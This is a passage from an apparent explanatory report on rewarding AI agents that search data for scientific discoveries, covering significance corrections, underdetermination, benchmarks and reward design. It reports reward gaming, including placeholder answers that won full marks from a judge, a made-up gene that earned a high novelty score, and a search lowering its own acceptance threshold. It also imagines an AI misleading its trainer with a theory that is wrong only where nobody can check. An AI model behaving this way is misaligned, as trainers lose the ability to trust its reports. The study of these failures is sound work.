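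Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories. One language-model agent works out something measurable that should be true if the hypothesis is right, and designs a test of it. Another runs the test and obtains a p-value, which the system converts into an e-value:

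e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5 / √p. Pattern (e), with a p-value of 0.02, has an e-value of about 3.5, well short of 20. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. Three independent batches with p-values of 0.02 would also be enough, since their e-values multiply to about 44. A p-value of 1 halves the product, so failed tests count against the hypothesis.

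One of POPPER's examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to communicate. The first test looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and gave a p-value of 1, for a total of 0.5. In the second, ZAP70 and related genes tended to be active in the same tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which brought the total to 30.78. The totals are consistent with κ = 0.5 if the third test counted as a p-value of 1.

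The guarantee requires POPPER to choose each test without seeing the data that test will use. POPPER tries to ensure this by choosing from descriptions of the available datasets. The hospital's AI could not simply run ten overlapping tests on the same patients and multiply the results.

A second requirement, which is harder to check, is that if the main hypothesis is false, every effect tested for must also be absent. The second ZAP70 test may violate this, because two genes can be active in the same immune tissues without either regulating the other. POPPER uses a language model to screen out irrelevant tests, so its statistical guarantee depends partly on that model's scientific judgement. Huang and colleagues report that the system matched nine doctoral-level specialists at validating biological hypotheses and took about a tenth of the time.

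The 5% limit also applies to each hypothesis separately. If an AI tested 1,000 false hypotheses with POPPER, up to 50 could pass, and the base-rate problem would return. Requiring a total of 20,000 instead of 20 would limit the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but few real effects would reach it.

### Training agents to test properly

All of these corrections start from a p-value, so they fail if the p-value is wrong. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer data, where a few patients with extreme values created an apparent link between the number of mutations in a tumour and its purity. GPT-5.4 detected the outliers but still used a method that they could distort. A rank-based method found no significant link.

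To train a better agent, they generated 8,642 artificial problems with known answers. The main part of the reward depends on how close the agent's p-value is to the correct one. Both are first converted to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result is from what chance would produce, and capped at 5:

p-value reward = e^(−|z reported − z correct|)

A gap of one standard deviation gives a reward of 0.37. This part counts for 90% of the total, and a correct verdict at the 5% level counts for the remaining 10%.

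The researchers tested the agent on 425 problems from economics, biology and medicine. On the hard problems, their 14-billion-parameter model reached the correct verdict 65.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for GPT-5.4. It had both the correct verdict and an accurate p-value in 33.0% of attempts, compared with 30.5% for GPT-5.4. On the easy problems, GPT-5.4 did better, with 92.9% correct verdicts against 87.4%. This is good progress for a small model, but it still got the verdict or the p-value wrong in two-thirds of its attempts at hard problems.

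The training covers one hypothesis at a time. Miao and colleagues note that their evaluation does not assess corrections for multiple comparisons or whether an effect is large enough to matter. An agent could therefore score perfectly and still fill its reports with chance findings, as the sound programs in the employment trials did. Rewarding low p-values would further encourage the agent to select them.

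### Trivial patterns pass

None of these methods removes pattern (a). Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients are pregnant and 55% of all patients are female. If sex and pregnancy were unrelated, the chance that all 1,000 would be female is about 10⁻²⁶⁰. Multiplying this by a billion to correct for a billion tests makes no practical difference. The pattern reappears in every new batch, and its e-value is enormous. Even if the agent picked it in only one run in a thousand, the replay correction could raise its p-value by a factor of 1,000 at most.

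Stricter tests increase the share of reported patterns that are trivial. Suppose a search tests 100 trivial patterns and 1,000 others, of which ten are real discoveries. At the 0.05 level, we would expect all 100 trivial patterns to pass, along with eight of the real discoveries and about 50 chance findings, so 63% of the reported patterns are trivial. At the much stricter level needed to correct for 1,770 tests, almost no chance findings pass, but on average fewer than one of the ten real discoveries does either. About 99% of the patterns that still earn a reward are then trivial.

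## Theories that fit all the data and are still false

Suppose pattern (f), the lower rate of dementia among users of a certain drug, has passed every test so far. The AI's theory of what produces the pattern, that the drug protects the brain, may still be false. The pattern describes what we would find in more records of the same kind, while the theory also predicts what would happen if doctors gave the drug to patients who don't take it now. Other theories can imply the same pattern but predict something different for those patients. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available data fit two or more incompatible theories equally well.

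### Duhem, Quine and Stanford

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not what. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Their calculations led them to Neptune in 1846. Mercury strayed too, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another unseen planet, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's law.

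W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement no matter what they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones once instruments or background knowledge improve. Their reply suggests that underdetermination can be temporary, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge a theory using only the data they already have.

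Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well as the accepted one and were themselves accepted later. This is a more practical worry, because scientists usually accept a theory for beating the rivals they can think of. Critics answer that much of an old theory often survives in its successor. Newton's formulas, for example, still work very well for slow objects, so observing slow objects could never have shown that the formulas were wrong.

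### Kinetic energy at low speed

Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity give different formulas for the energy of a moving object with mass m and speed v, where c is the speed of light:

Newton: E = ½mv²

Einstein: E = mc² × (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Einstein's energy divided by Newton's |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000075 |
| 10% | 1.0076 |
| 50% | 1.24 |
| 90% | 3.2 |

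Even 1% of light speed is about 3,000 kilometres per second. For a rifle bullet, the formulas differ by about eight parts in a trillion.

Suppose an AI has a table of measurements at 1% of light speed, each with a random error of 1%. It would need about 71,000 measurements before the gap between the formulas reached twice the typical error of the average, and a tiny calibration error in the instrument would still hide the gap. At 90% of light speed, one measurement is enough. Measuring at higher speeds therefore helps far more here than adding measurements at the same speed.

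Holding out data doesn't help, because a trainer who hides a tenth of the slow measurements can still test the formulas only on slow measurements. Preferring the simpler formula would favor Newton's, which is the false one. Countless other formulas also fit the slow measurements. For example, Newton's formula multiplied by 1 + ¾v²/c² matches Einstein's to within a few parts in a billion at 1% of light speed, but gives only half the right energy at 90%.

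### The rival explanation of pattern (f)

The dementia pattern has a different problem, because the rival theories agree across the whole range of the table. Suppose that 4,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients take the drug, and that dementia later affects 3% of them and 5% of the others. According to the protective-drug theory, everyone's risk is 5% without the drug and 3% with it. According to the healthier-users theory, the drug does nothing. Frail patients have a 9% risk and robust patients a 1% risk, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to robust ones:

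| | Protective drug | Healthier users |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the table | 3% | ¼ × 9% + ¾ × 1% = 3% |
| Non-users in the table | 5% | ½ × 9% + ½ × 1% = 5% |
| Patients given the drug at random | 3% | 4.6% |
| Patients denied it at random | 5% | 4.6% |

Frailty is a confounder, a factor that affects both who takes the drug and who develops dementia. If the table has no column for it, both theories make the records equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, a doctor who considers the theories equally plausible before seeing the data should still do so after 20,000 rows, or 20 million. The 5,000 held-out rows come from the same doctors, so they can't distinguish the theories either.

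This mistake has happened on a large scale in medicine. For years, observational studies found much less heart disease among women who took hormone therapy after menopause. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and reported in 2002 that heart disease was more common among those taking the hormones. Hormone users in the observational studies were healthier to begin with, but that probably explains only part of the conflict, since women in the trial also tended to start treatment later than those users had.

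### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the law behind the data. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in solar systems kept out of training had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

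They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newtonian mechanics, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas was then applied to the model's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems, and it found a different law for each. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force did not depend on distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

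A formula search returns a formula however erratic its input is, so the strange formulas show that the model's forces followed no consistent law, not that the model had learned five odd ones. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's own mass, which can hardly be inferred from its orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in the formula tests by giving the model two known force values for each test system, so the failure looks real, at least for this model.

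Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this result to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop errors from accumulating. When this model was given a long stretch of past orbit, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When it was given only the most recent positions, its internal values came to represent Newton's forces. Both approaches were compatible with the orbits, and which one the model learned depended on an assumption about how much history matters. The researchers knew which answer they wanted when they chose that assumption, but someone studying an unknown phenomenon would not.

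### Good fits and bad explanations

Language-model agents show a similar gap. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests them in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles that pull on visible ones. An agent runs experiments, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes a world if its prediction error is below 10% and a language-model judge, using an expert's marking guide, scores its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

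GPT-5.5 had the lowest typical error, 0.002 against 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But with five attempts per world, it passed only 36% of the worlds, while Claude passed 50%. With more rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it chose a type of law early and then only adjusted the numbers. The judge was another Claude model and could have been biased towards Claude's explanations, although it rated GPT-5.5's higher when there were few experiments. The average explanation scores, 0.61 and 0.59, were too close to rank the two models.

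Fixed datasets are closer to the hospital's situation. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 118 problems with real data from six disciplines. They scored each proposed formula for its fit to held-out data and for scientific validity, meaning how many constraints from the literature it satisfied. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties in validity as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the gap in fit was large, the figure rose only to 66.4%. On one problem in nuclear physics, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

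These validity scores take their constraints from accepted science, so a correct formula that violated one of those constraints would lose marks.

Another way to separate laws from mere regularities is to check whether a formula compresses the data, meaning that the formula and its remaining errors take less space to write down than the observations. *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge* (2026) applied this test to 252 relations that an AI agent had accepted after checking their predictions on held-out data, and found that 216 of them (86%) compressed nothing. The test is useful for removing weak regularities, but it doesn't help choose between strong theories. Newton's formula would compress measurements of slow-moving objects extremely well, even though it fails at high speeds.

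### Benchmarks that memory alone can't solve

If a model already knows the right formula, finding it in data proves little. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore rearranges 111 physics equations to solve for an unusual variable and adds 128 new problems that combine familiar terms with invented ones. The best system solved 31.5% of the rearranged equations, but the models tested are now old.

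NewtonBench changes the laws of physics themselves. In one task, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark has 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics, and the agent being tested chooses its own experiments. In November 2026, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* reported an average score of 72.1% for a model called Muse-Glimmer-30B, with added software that records every hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. No combination of model and method in that study scored above 17.6% on the hardest laws inside complex systems.

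The same study shows how agents end up with false theories even when they can run experiments. Of 243 runs without the added software, 25.1% included claims that the agent's own data did not support. In 15.7%, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The software reduced these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the models' results depend on memory. They first asked each model to write down the published formula from a list of the variables, without any data. All 14 models succeeded on 11 of the 118 problems, and none succeeded on 46. They then built simulators that each added a new term to the published formula. The models recovered the published part for 92% of the well-remembered problems and 61% of the unfamiliar ones, but they recovered the complete law only 12 to 13% of the time, whether or not they remembered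 the published formula. The best model, GPT-6, recovered the complete law 42% of the time. In the simulator based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, every model found the textbook formula but missed the extra term.

An AI with good scientific knowledge may therefore explain a new dataset with the nearest familiar theory and miss what is new. It could also make the opposite mistake and report new laws where there are none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a simulated room with ordinary physics and a decorative grey tile that has no effect on motion, so any new law a model reports there is false.

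### When a theory guides the choice of data

An AI can also mislead itself through its choice of what to examine. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists trying to understand an artificial world with 20 or 100 measurable properties. Each scientist was a small neural network that compressed its observations into a simpler description, its "theory". The scientists differed in how they chose the next observation. Confirmers looked near cases their theory explained well, and falsifiers looked near cases it explained badly. A third type looked near cases where their theory disagreed with a colleague's. Novelty seekers looked far from everything they had seen, and the rest chose at random.

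The table compares each strategy with random choice over 9,060 simulations. Negative numbers mean smaller errors, in the simulation's own units.

| Strategy | Error on the scientists' own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement between theories | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

The confirmers' theories fit their own data best but were the least accurate about the world as a whole. All three theory-guided strategies produced less varied observations, which were easier to explain. Starting with a better theory did not change the ranking of the strategies.

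Fit was still informative among groups that used the same strategy, because those with smaller errors on their own data tended to have smaller errors on the world. It was misleading for comparing groups that had chosen their data differently. A trainer would be misled in the same way by comparing two AIs on how well each explains the subset it chose to analyse, and could avoid this by scoring both on the same random sample.

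The simulation is weaker evidence against testing theories against each other than it first appears, because its scientists had to describe an entire world and their theories were compressed summaries without causes. Observations that separate two theories can show which is better while leaving most of the world unexplored. If both theories are poor, the scientists have spent their effort on a narrow dispute. Mixing in randomly chosen observations would reduce that risk, but the theory-guided scientists already made 10% of their choices at random, and that was not enough.

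### Prediction and accommodation

Many scientists are more impressed when a theory predicts a new fact than when it fits a known one. Patrick Maher illustrated this in 1988 with a coin-toss example. One person correctly predicts 99 tosses, and another writes down the 99 results after seeing them. Each then predicts the hundredth toss. Their lists are identical, but we would trust only the first person, who presumably has some method.

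What counts as new is less clear. As Champion recounts in *Strong Novelty Regained*, John Worrall argued that an old fact can still strongly support a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Because it is hard to find out which facts someone used, Michael Gardner proposed counting a fact as new if the theorist did not know it. By that standard, few published facts would be new to a language model that has read much of the scientific literature, so a strict trainer would need observations made after the model's training ended.

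Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered an explanation in 2004 that depends on overfitting, which means adjusting a theory so closely to the data that it captures accidents of the sample. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points and still predict the eleventh badly. A successful prediction is evidence that this has not happened. But if we can see that the theorist guarded against overfitting, they argued, accommodation is not a defect. One such safeguard is the Akaike information criterion:

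AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers in the theory, L is the probability of the data under the theory's best-fitting version, and lower scores are better. Adding another adjustable number improves the score only if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as likely.

Others think prediction shows more than this. Eric Barnes argued in 2008 that someone who commits to a theory before the evidence arrives probably has good background reasons, and that a successful prediction is evidence for those reasons too. Peter Lipton had earlier suggested that a theorist who already knows the data has a motive to fudge the theory until it fits. This seems especially relevant to an AI rewarded for fitting the data.

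Hitchcock and Sober's account explains well why held-out data are useful, but neither explanation of pattern (f) is overfitted, and both predict the held-out rows correctly. The protective-drug theory would even score better on the AIC, because it needs two adjustable numbers while the healthier-users theory needs four. That advantage has nothing to do with what the drug does. A fact helps to choose between these theories only if they disagree about it, whether or not the fact is new.

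### Looking for disagreement in the same table

Sometimes the existing data already contain such a fact. The drug should have no effect on road accidents, but robust, careful patients probably have fewer of them. Suppose 4% of the non-users later come in after an accident. If users are similar to non-users, we would expect 160 of the 4,000 users to come in too. If they are healthier, we might expect 3%, or 120. Finding 120 would be about 300 times as likely under a rate of 3% as under 4%. This would be strong evidence that the users differ from other patients, although the drug might also protect the brain.

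Timing could help too. If doctors avoid prescribing the drug to patients whose memory has begun to fail, the gap in dementia should be widest soon after the prescription and then shrink. A drug that slows the disease would more likely produce a gap that lasts or grows.

A trainer could have a second AI look for such tests by asking it for a theory that fits the table equally well but makes at least one different prediction. Fa and Culjak (2026) propose a similar standard in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They want every claim from an AI analysis of existing data to come with the AI's best attempts to disprove it, which now take almost as little effort as the analysis.

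To show why, they gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods, but their results conflict less than they seem to. One agent estimated that depression scores, which range from 0 to 27, fall by 0.045 points for each additional 10 units of vitamin D. The other estimated a rise of 0.005, with a confidence interval from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. Even if the agents had agreed, the survey could not have shown whether vitamin D improves mood or depressed people spend less time in the sun.

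In the November NewtonBench study, a round of attempted refutations before the final answer raised the accuracy of two Gemini models by about seven percentage points but did not improve Muse-Glimmer-30B. Considering more candidate hypotheses at each step also helped on a chemistry benchmark, where accuracy rose from 74% with one or two candidates to 79% with four, then changed little with up to 16. Stanford's worry may apply here, because a single model's candidates all come from the same training and could all leave out the same alternative.

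A program can also check whether a formula follows from accepted theory. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-Descartes, which generates formulas from data and then tries to derive them with a theorem prover. This check would catch many absurd formulas. But nobody could derive Einstein's energy formula from Newton's laws, so a trainer who required a derivation in 1900 would have rejected the better theory.

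### New settings and interventions

When rival theories make the same predictions for all the data in the table, someone has to collect different data to distinguish them. Data from a second hospital would help only if its prescribing habits were different, since the same habits would produce the same misleading gap.

The most useful settings are those where something other than health decided who was treated. In Wales, only people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get a shingles vaccine. People born a few weeks either side of that date are otherwise very similar, so comparing them removes most of the healthy-user problem. In 2025 Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues used this rule to estimate that the vaccine reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. An AI could look for cases like this in existing records, provided that the table includes dates of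 birth and somebody tells it about the rule.

The most direct test is an intervention. If the hospital assigned the drug at random, the protective-drug theory would predict dementia rates of 3% and 5% in the two groups, and the healthier-users theory would predict 4.6% in both. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the protective effect, and would have to follow them for years. *Model Discovery Agent* uses a similar test in simulation, scoring its AI on how well it forecasts the results of interventions it has not seen. Fa and Culjak conclude that "more analysis is not a substitute for discriminating experiments". They are right about the hospital's table as it stands, but the Welsh study shows that an accident of policy can sometimes serve as the experiment.

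### A reward that has to come before the evidence

A trainer rewarding the AI today can't use the result of a trial that will finish in five years, so the reward can depend only on how well the theory fits the existing data and how convincing it seems to a judge. If two theories fit equally well, the judge's preference decides which earns the higher reward. Suppose the judge prefers "the drug protects the brain" to "healthier people take the drug" 70% of the time because the first sounds more like a discovery. Training would then push the AI towards protective explanations, however often they turned out to be false.

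An AI that wanted to mislead its trainer could look for a theory that is correct wherever the trainer can check it and wrong where nobody can yet. If the trainer only had measurements of slow-moving objects, the AI could propose Newton's formula. An honest AI might propose the same formula by mistake, and it would fit the data equally well. A better statistical test on the same data would not distinguish the two cases, but inspecting the AI's reasoning might.

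Trainers can shorten the wait by testing the AI on trials that have already been run. They could give it only the hormone studies published before 2002, ask it to predict the result of a randomised trial, and score the answer immediately. A current model's training data almost certainly includes the trial's result, so this works properly only with results that are unpublished or appeared after its training ended. The theories tested this way are also a biased sample, because researchers run trials only on theories that somebody already took seriously.

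Simulated worlds avoid the wait, since the trainer wrote the laws and can check the theory directly against them. Wiemann and colleagues think reinforcement learning could raise scores on their benchmark, because models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one. They caution that higher scores would not show that the skill carries over to real science.

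## Combining the checks into a reward, and how it can be gamed

No single check picks out patterns that are real, non-trivial and new, so a trainer has to combine several into one reward. How the trainer combines them determines how high a bad pattern can score, and training will favour whatever gets past the weakest check.

### Adding scores or setting gates

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Suppose the trainer scores each pattern from 0 to 1 for evidence and for novelty and pays the average. A gate works differently. It sets a minimum for each score, and a pattern that falls below any minimum earns nothing. With invented scores, the two methods compare as follows:

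| Pattern | Evidence | Novelty | Average | Average, with gates at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pregnant patients are female | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (e) Blood type B and Tuesdays | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| (f) The drug and dementia | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The average ranks (f) first, but the hospital's table contains far more patterns like (e), so an AI that earns 0.60 for each one does best by reporting as many as it can. Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If evidence has a weight of w, a truism with perfect evidence earns w and a novel claim with no evidence earns 1 − w, so one of the two always earns at least half the maximum.

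*Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, from the drug-discovery company Owkin, describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to propose proteins that new cancer drugs could target. Five language-model judges scored each proposal for novelty, scientific rationale, suitability as a drug target, clinical feasibility and revenue, and Owkin combined the scores into one reward. In early experiments, the model proposed treating liver cancer by targeting TREG3R. The proposal had a plausible explanation and a high novelty score, but TREG3R is not a real gene. Owkin then added a program that looks up each gene in reference tables and gives any proposal with an invalid gene a reward of 0 before the judges see it.

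*ExTra* (2026), a method for training language models, also uses a gate. It gives an answer a bonus for differing in meaning from other answers to the same question, but only if the answer is correct.

Other projects still average the scores from their checks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for reproducing figures from published papers. A judge scores five qualities, including whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat, and the reward is the average. An agent that cheated could in principle still score 0.8, although cheating would probably lower some of the other scores too.

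Combining gates can reject most real discoveries. Five independent gates that each keep 80% of them together keep only about a third. Strict gates also leave a model with little to learn from. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, but if every attempt fails a gate, they all score zero and there is no better one to reinforce. Miao and colleagues, who give no reward for an answer in the wrong format, discard such groups and generate new ones. This is practical if one attempt in ten succeeds, but not if only one in a thousand does.

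### A funnel of 1,000 candidates

An invented example shows how good the novelty filter has to be. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 patterns, of which 900 are true but trivial or already known, 90 reflect no real effect, and 10 are new and true. A significance test at the 0.05 level passes essentially all of the 900, 5% of the 90, and 8 of the 10. The novelty filter then keeps 80% of the new, true patterns that passed. It also keeps all the chance findings, since nobody has reported them.

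| Stage | Trivial or known | No real effect | New and true | Share that is new and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1% |
| After the significance test | 900 | 4.5 | 8 | 0.9% |
| After a filter that removes 95% of the old patterns | 45 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 11% |
| After a filter that removes 99.5% of them instead | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 42% |

The significance test alone slightly lowers the share of discoveries, because it removes two of them and almost no old patterns. One of the two filters lets through ten times as many old patterns as the other, although they seem similar in theory.

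Existing filters may fall well short of both. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, the better of two models recognised 68.5% of disguised papers when it had to search for the source. A filter with that success rate would let through 284 old patterns, and about 2% of all the patterns that passed would be discoveries. Truisms should be easier to recognise than disguised papers, and two filters together can remove more than one alone. But if a literature search and a novelty judge both fail on unusual wording, adding the second will remove few extra patterns.

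Once the better filter is in place, stricter statistical testing helps only modestly. Lowering the significance threshold to 0.005 raises the share of discoveries from 42% to about 45%, but reduces their number from 6.4 to 4. A second test on held-out data, with the same power and error rate as the first, raises the share to 52% and keeps about five discoveries. After that test, most of the remaining errors are old patterns.

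### What training does to the funnel

The funnel's numbers hold only for a fixed mix of candidates, and training changes the mix. Suppose the 4.5 old patterns that pass the better filter do so because of their unfamiliar wording, and that training leads the AI to word a tenth of its old patterns that way. About 94 old patterns then pass. The number of rewarded patterns rises from 15 to 105, which would look like rapid progress on a training chart, but the share that are discoveries falls from 42% to 6%.

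A model games a reward when it raises its score by means that don't produce what the score was meant to measure. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports several forms of this in a 14-billion-parameter model being trained to answer research questions with new ideas. A language-model judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. Some ideas became excessively long, some very specific but irrelevant, and others vague. In the most striking cases, the model wrote a placeholder such as "the answer part" instead of an idea. The judge, which had the abstract in its prompt, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the model full marks.

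Unfamiliar wording threatens a novelty filter more directly. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 50 ideas from papers published between January and October 2025, removed identifying details, and gave them to four automatic evaluators. One was GPT-5.5 without a search tool, two could search the web, and one had a database that contained the original papers. The evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of these published ideas as novel. The one with the database rated all of them as novel, even though it retrieved the original paper for 80% of them. If a program had withheld the reward whenever that evaluator retrieved the source, only 20% would have passed. The test contained no new ideas, so it can't show how many new ideas this rule would wrongly reject.

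For an AI that searches data, most ways of gaming a novelty reward are still predictions:

| Method | Example from the hospital | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure combinations of conditions | Smokers with blood type A admitted on Tuesdays have more lung disease | Predicted for data patterns. Salimi and colleagues observed over-specific, irrelevant research ideas. |
| Unfamiliar wording for known facts | "Nicotine-dependent inpatients show excess obstructive airway morbidity" | Predicted. Evaluators do mistake published ideas for new ones, but no study here shows a model learning to exploit this. |
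| Faulty analyses that produce surprise | Reversing the codes for sex makes every pregnant patient male | Predicted for data patterns. Owkin observed a non-existent gene earning a high novelty score. |
| Flattering or misleading the judge | A long report that calls a weak pattern "paradigm-shifting" | Observed for excessive length and placeholders. Flattery itself is only predicted. |

Repetition is another danger. Early in training, Owkin's model began to propose the same protein, CXCR4, for every type of cancer. Owkin attributes this to a lack of variety among the model's attempts, and restored some variety by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. A judge given one proposal at a time can't penalise repetition. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a proposal that repeats another from the same group earns at most zero, and one whose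 modifications have no effect gets a penalty. The equivalent of that penalty for data patterns would be one for irrelevant conditions, such as the blood type in pattern (d).

### A threshold that the search can lower

A trainer might try to keep out chance findings by raising the standard of evidence as the search goes on. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) applied this idea to an AI system that looks for stock-trading strategies and found that the search can lower its own standard.

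In Gençay's system, a language model proposes a strategy, a program simulates it on past prices, and a critic uses the results to steer the next proposal. The score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The best of 100 worthless strategies will usually have a respectable score by luck, so the system accepts a strategy only if it beats an estimate of what luck alone would produce:

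threshold = s × K(N)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores so far, and N is the number of strategies tried. K(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of N random scores would typically exceed the average. It is about 1.6 for ten strategies and 2.5 for 100. If s stays at 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.63 to 1.01 as the number of strategies grows from ten to 100.

But s can change. Suppose the search has tried 30 strategies whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. The threshold is 0.83, so the best strategy, which scores 0.75, fails. The search then adds 30 strategies that all score exactly the average. K rises from 2.07 to 2.35, but s falls to 0.28 because the total squared deviation is the same and there are twice as many strategies. The threshold drops to 0.66, so the strategy that scored 0.75 now passes.

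Gençay calls this variance dilution and derives an approximate formula for the effect of one more average strategy:

relative change in threshold ≈ −(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N)

The first factor comes from the falling standard deviation, and the 1/ln N term comes from the rising K. The result is negative whenever N is at least 3. With 30 strategies, adding an average strategy lowers the threshold by about 1%.

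Gençay proposes two defences. One is a floor, which treats the variance as at least 0.12, a value calibrated on earlier searches. In the example, the threshold would then fall only to 0.81. The other is a high-water mark, which never lets the threshold fall, so it would stay at 0.83. The strategy with a score of 0.75 still fails in both cases. The high-water mark leaves a milder problem, because once a search has an accepted strategy, bold experiments can permanently raise the threshold and make that strategy fail the final check. Running harmless filler is therefore safer than running bold experiments.

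Gençay counts every strategy, even though near-duplicates aren't really separate attempts, and reports the number of independent ones only afterwards. This is because, if only independent strategies were counted, near-duplicates would reduce N as well as s, and the threshold would fall even faster. By one measure, 100 strategies in these searches amounted to only six to eight independent ones.

The study covers 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most with a budget of 100 strategies. All 16 searches without a threshold reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with a threshold ended with "no certifiable discovery". Gençay then took the strategies selected in both groups and tested them on later prices that the searches hadn't used. Every 95% confidence interval included zero. The threshold therefore changed what the system reported, but there is no sign that it changed the quality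 of the strategies found.

The single accepted strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on the later prices, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Gençay takes this as a sign that the threshold can tell profitable strategies from worthless ones, but one unconfirmed success is weak evidence, because even a strict threshold would occasionally accept a worthless strategy. Nobody planted a profitable strategy in the data, so the study can't show how many profitable ones the threshold would reject. The confidence intervals typically extend 0.9 on either side, so some rejected strategies could have been moderately profitable.

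The threshold also saved money. A stopping rule ended the search once the best score had failed to exceed the threshold for three strategies in a row. The search reached the same verdict after eight or nine strategies and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80.

To test the weakness, Gençay used a script to insert 30 near-average duplicates into recordings of 12 searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 with no defence and 0.05 with the floor, and it never fell with the high-water mark. The trick therefore works, but there is only slight evidence that a model would discover it. When the critic could see the threshold, 69% of the strategies were near-duplicates, compared with 65% when it couldn't. With the high-water mark, the figure was 64%. Each condition had only three searches, and the difference almost disappeared under other definitions of a near-duplicate. The models also weren't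 trained on the outcome. Such training would give them far more opportunity to learn the trick.

The same problem can arise whenever a trainer calculates a standard from the AI's own output. If the hospital's trainer rewarded patterns that stood out from the AI's earlier ones, the AI could report many dull patterns first. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* partly guards against this. It scales rewards partly by how much the predicted gains of earlier proposals varied, but the scale can't fall below the variation among three reference runs and stays fixed within each segment of training.

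### Training on novelty and quality scores

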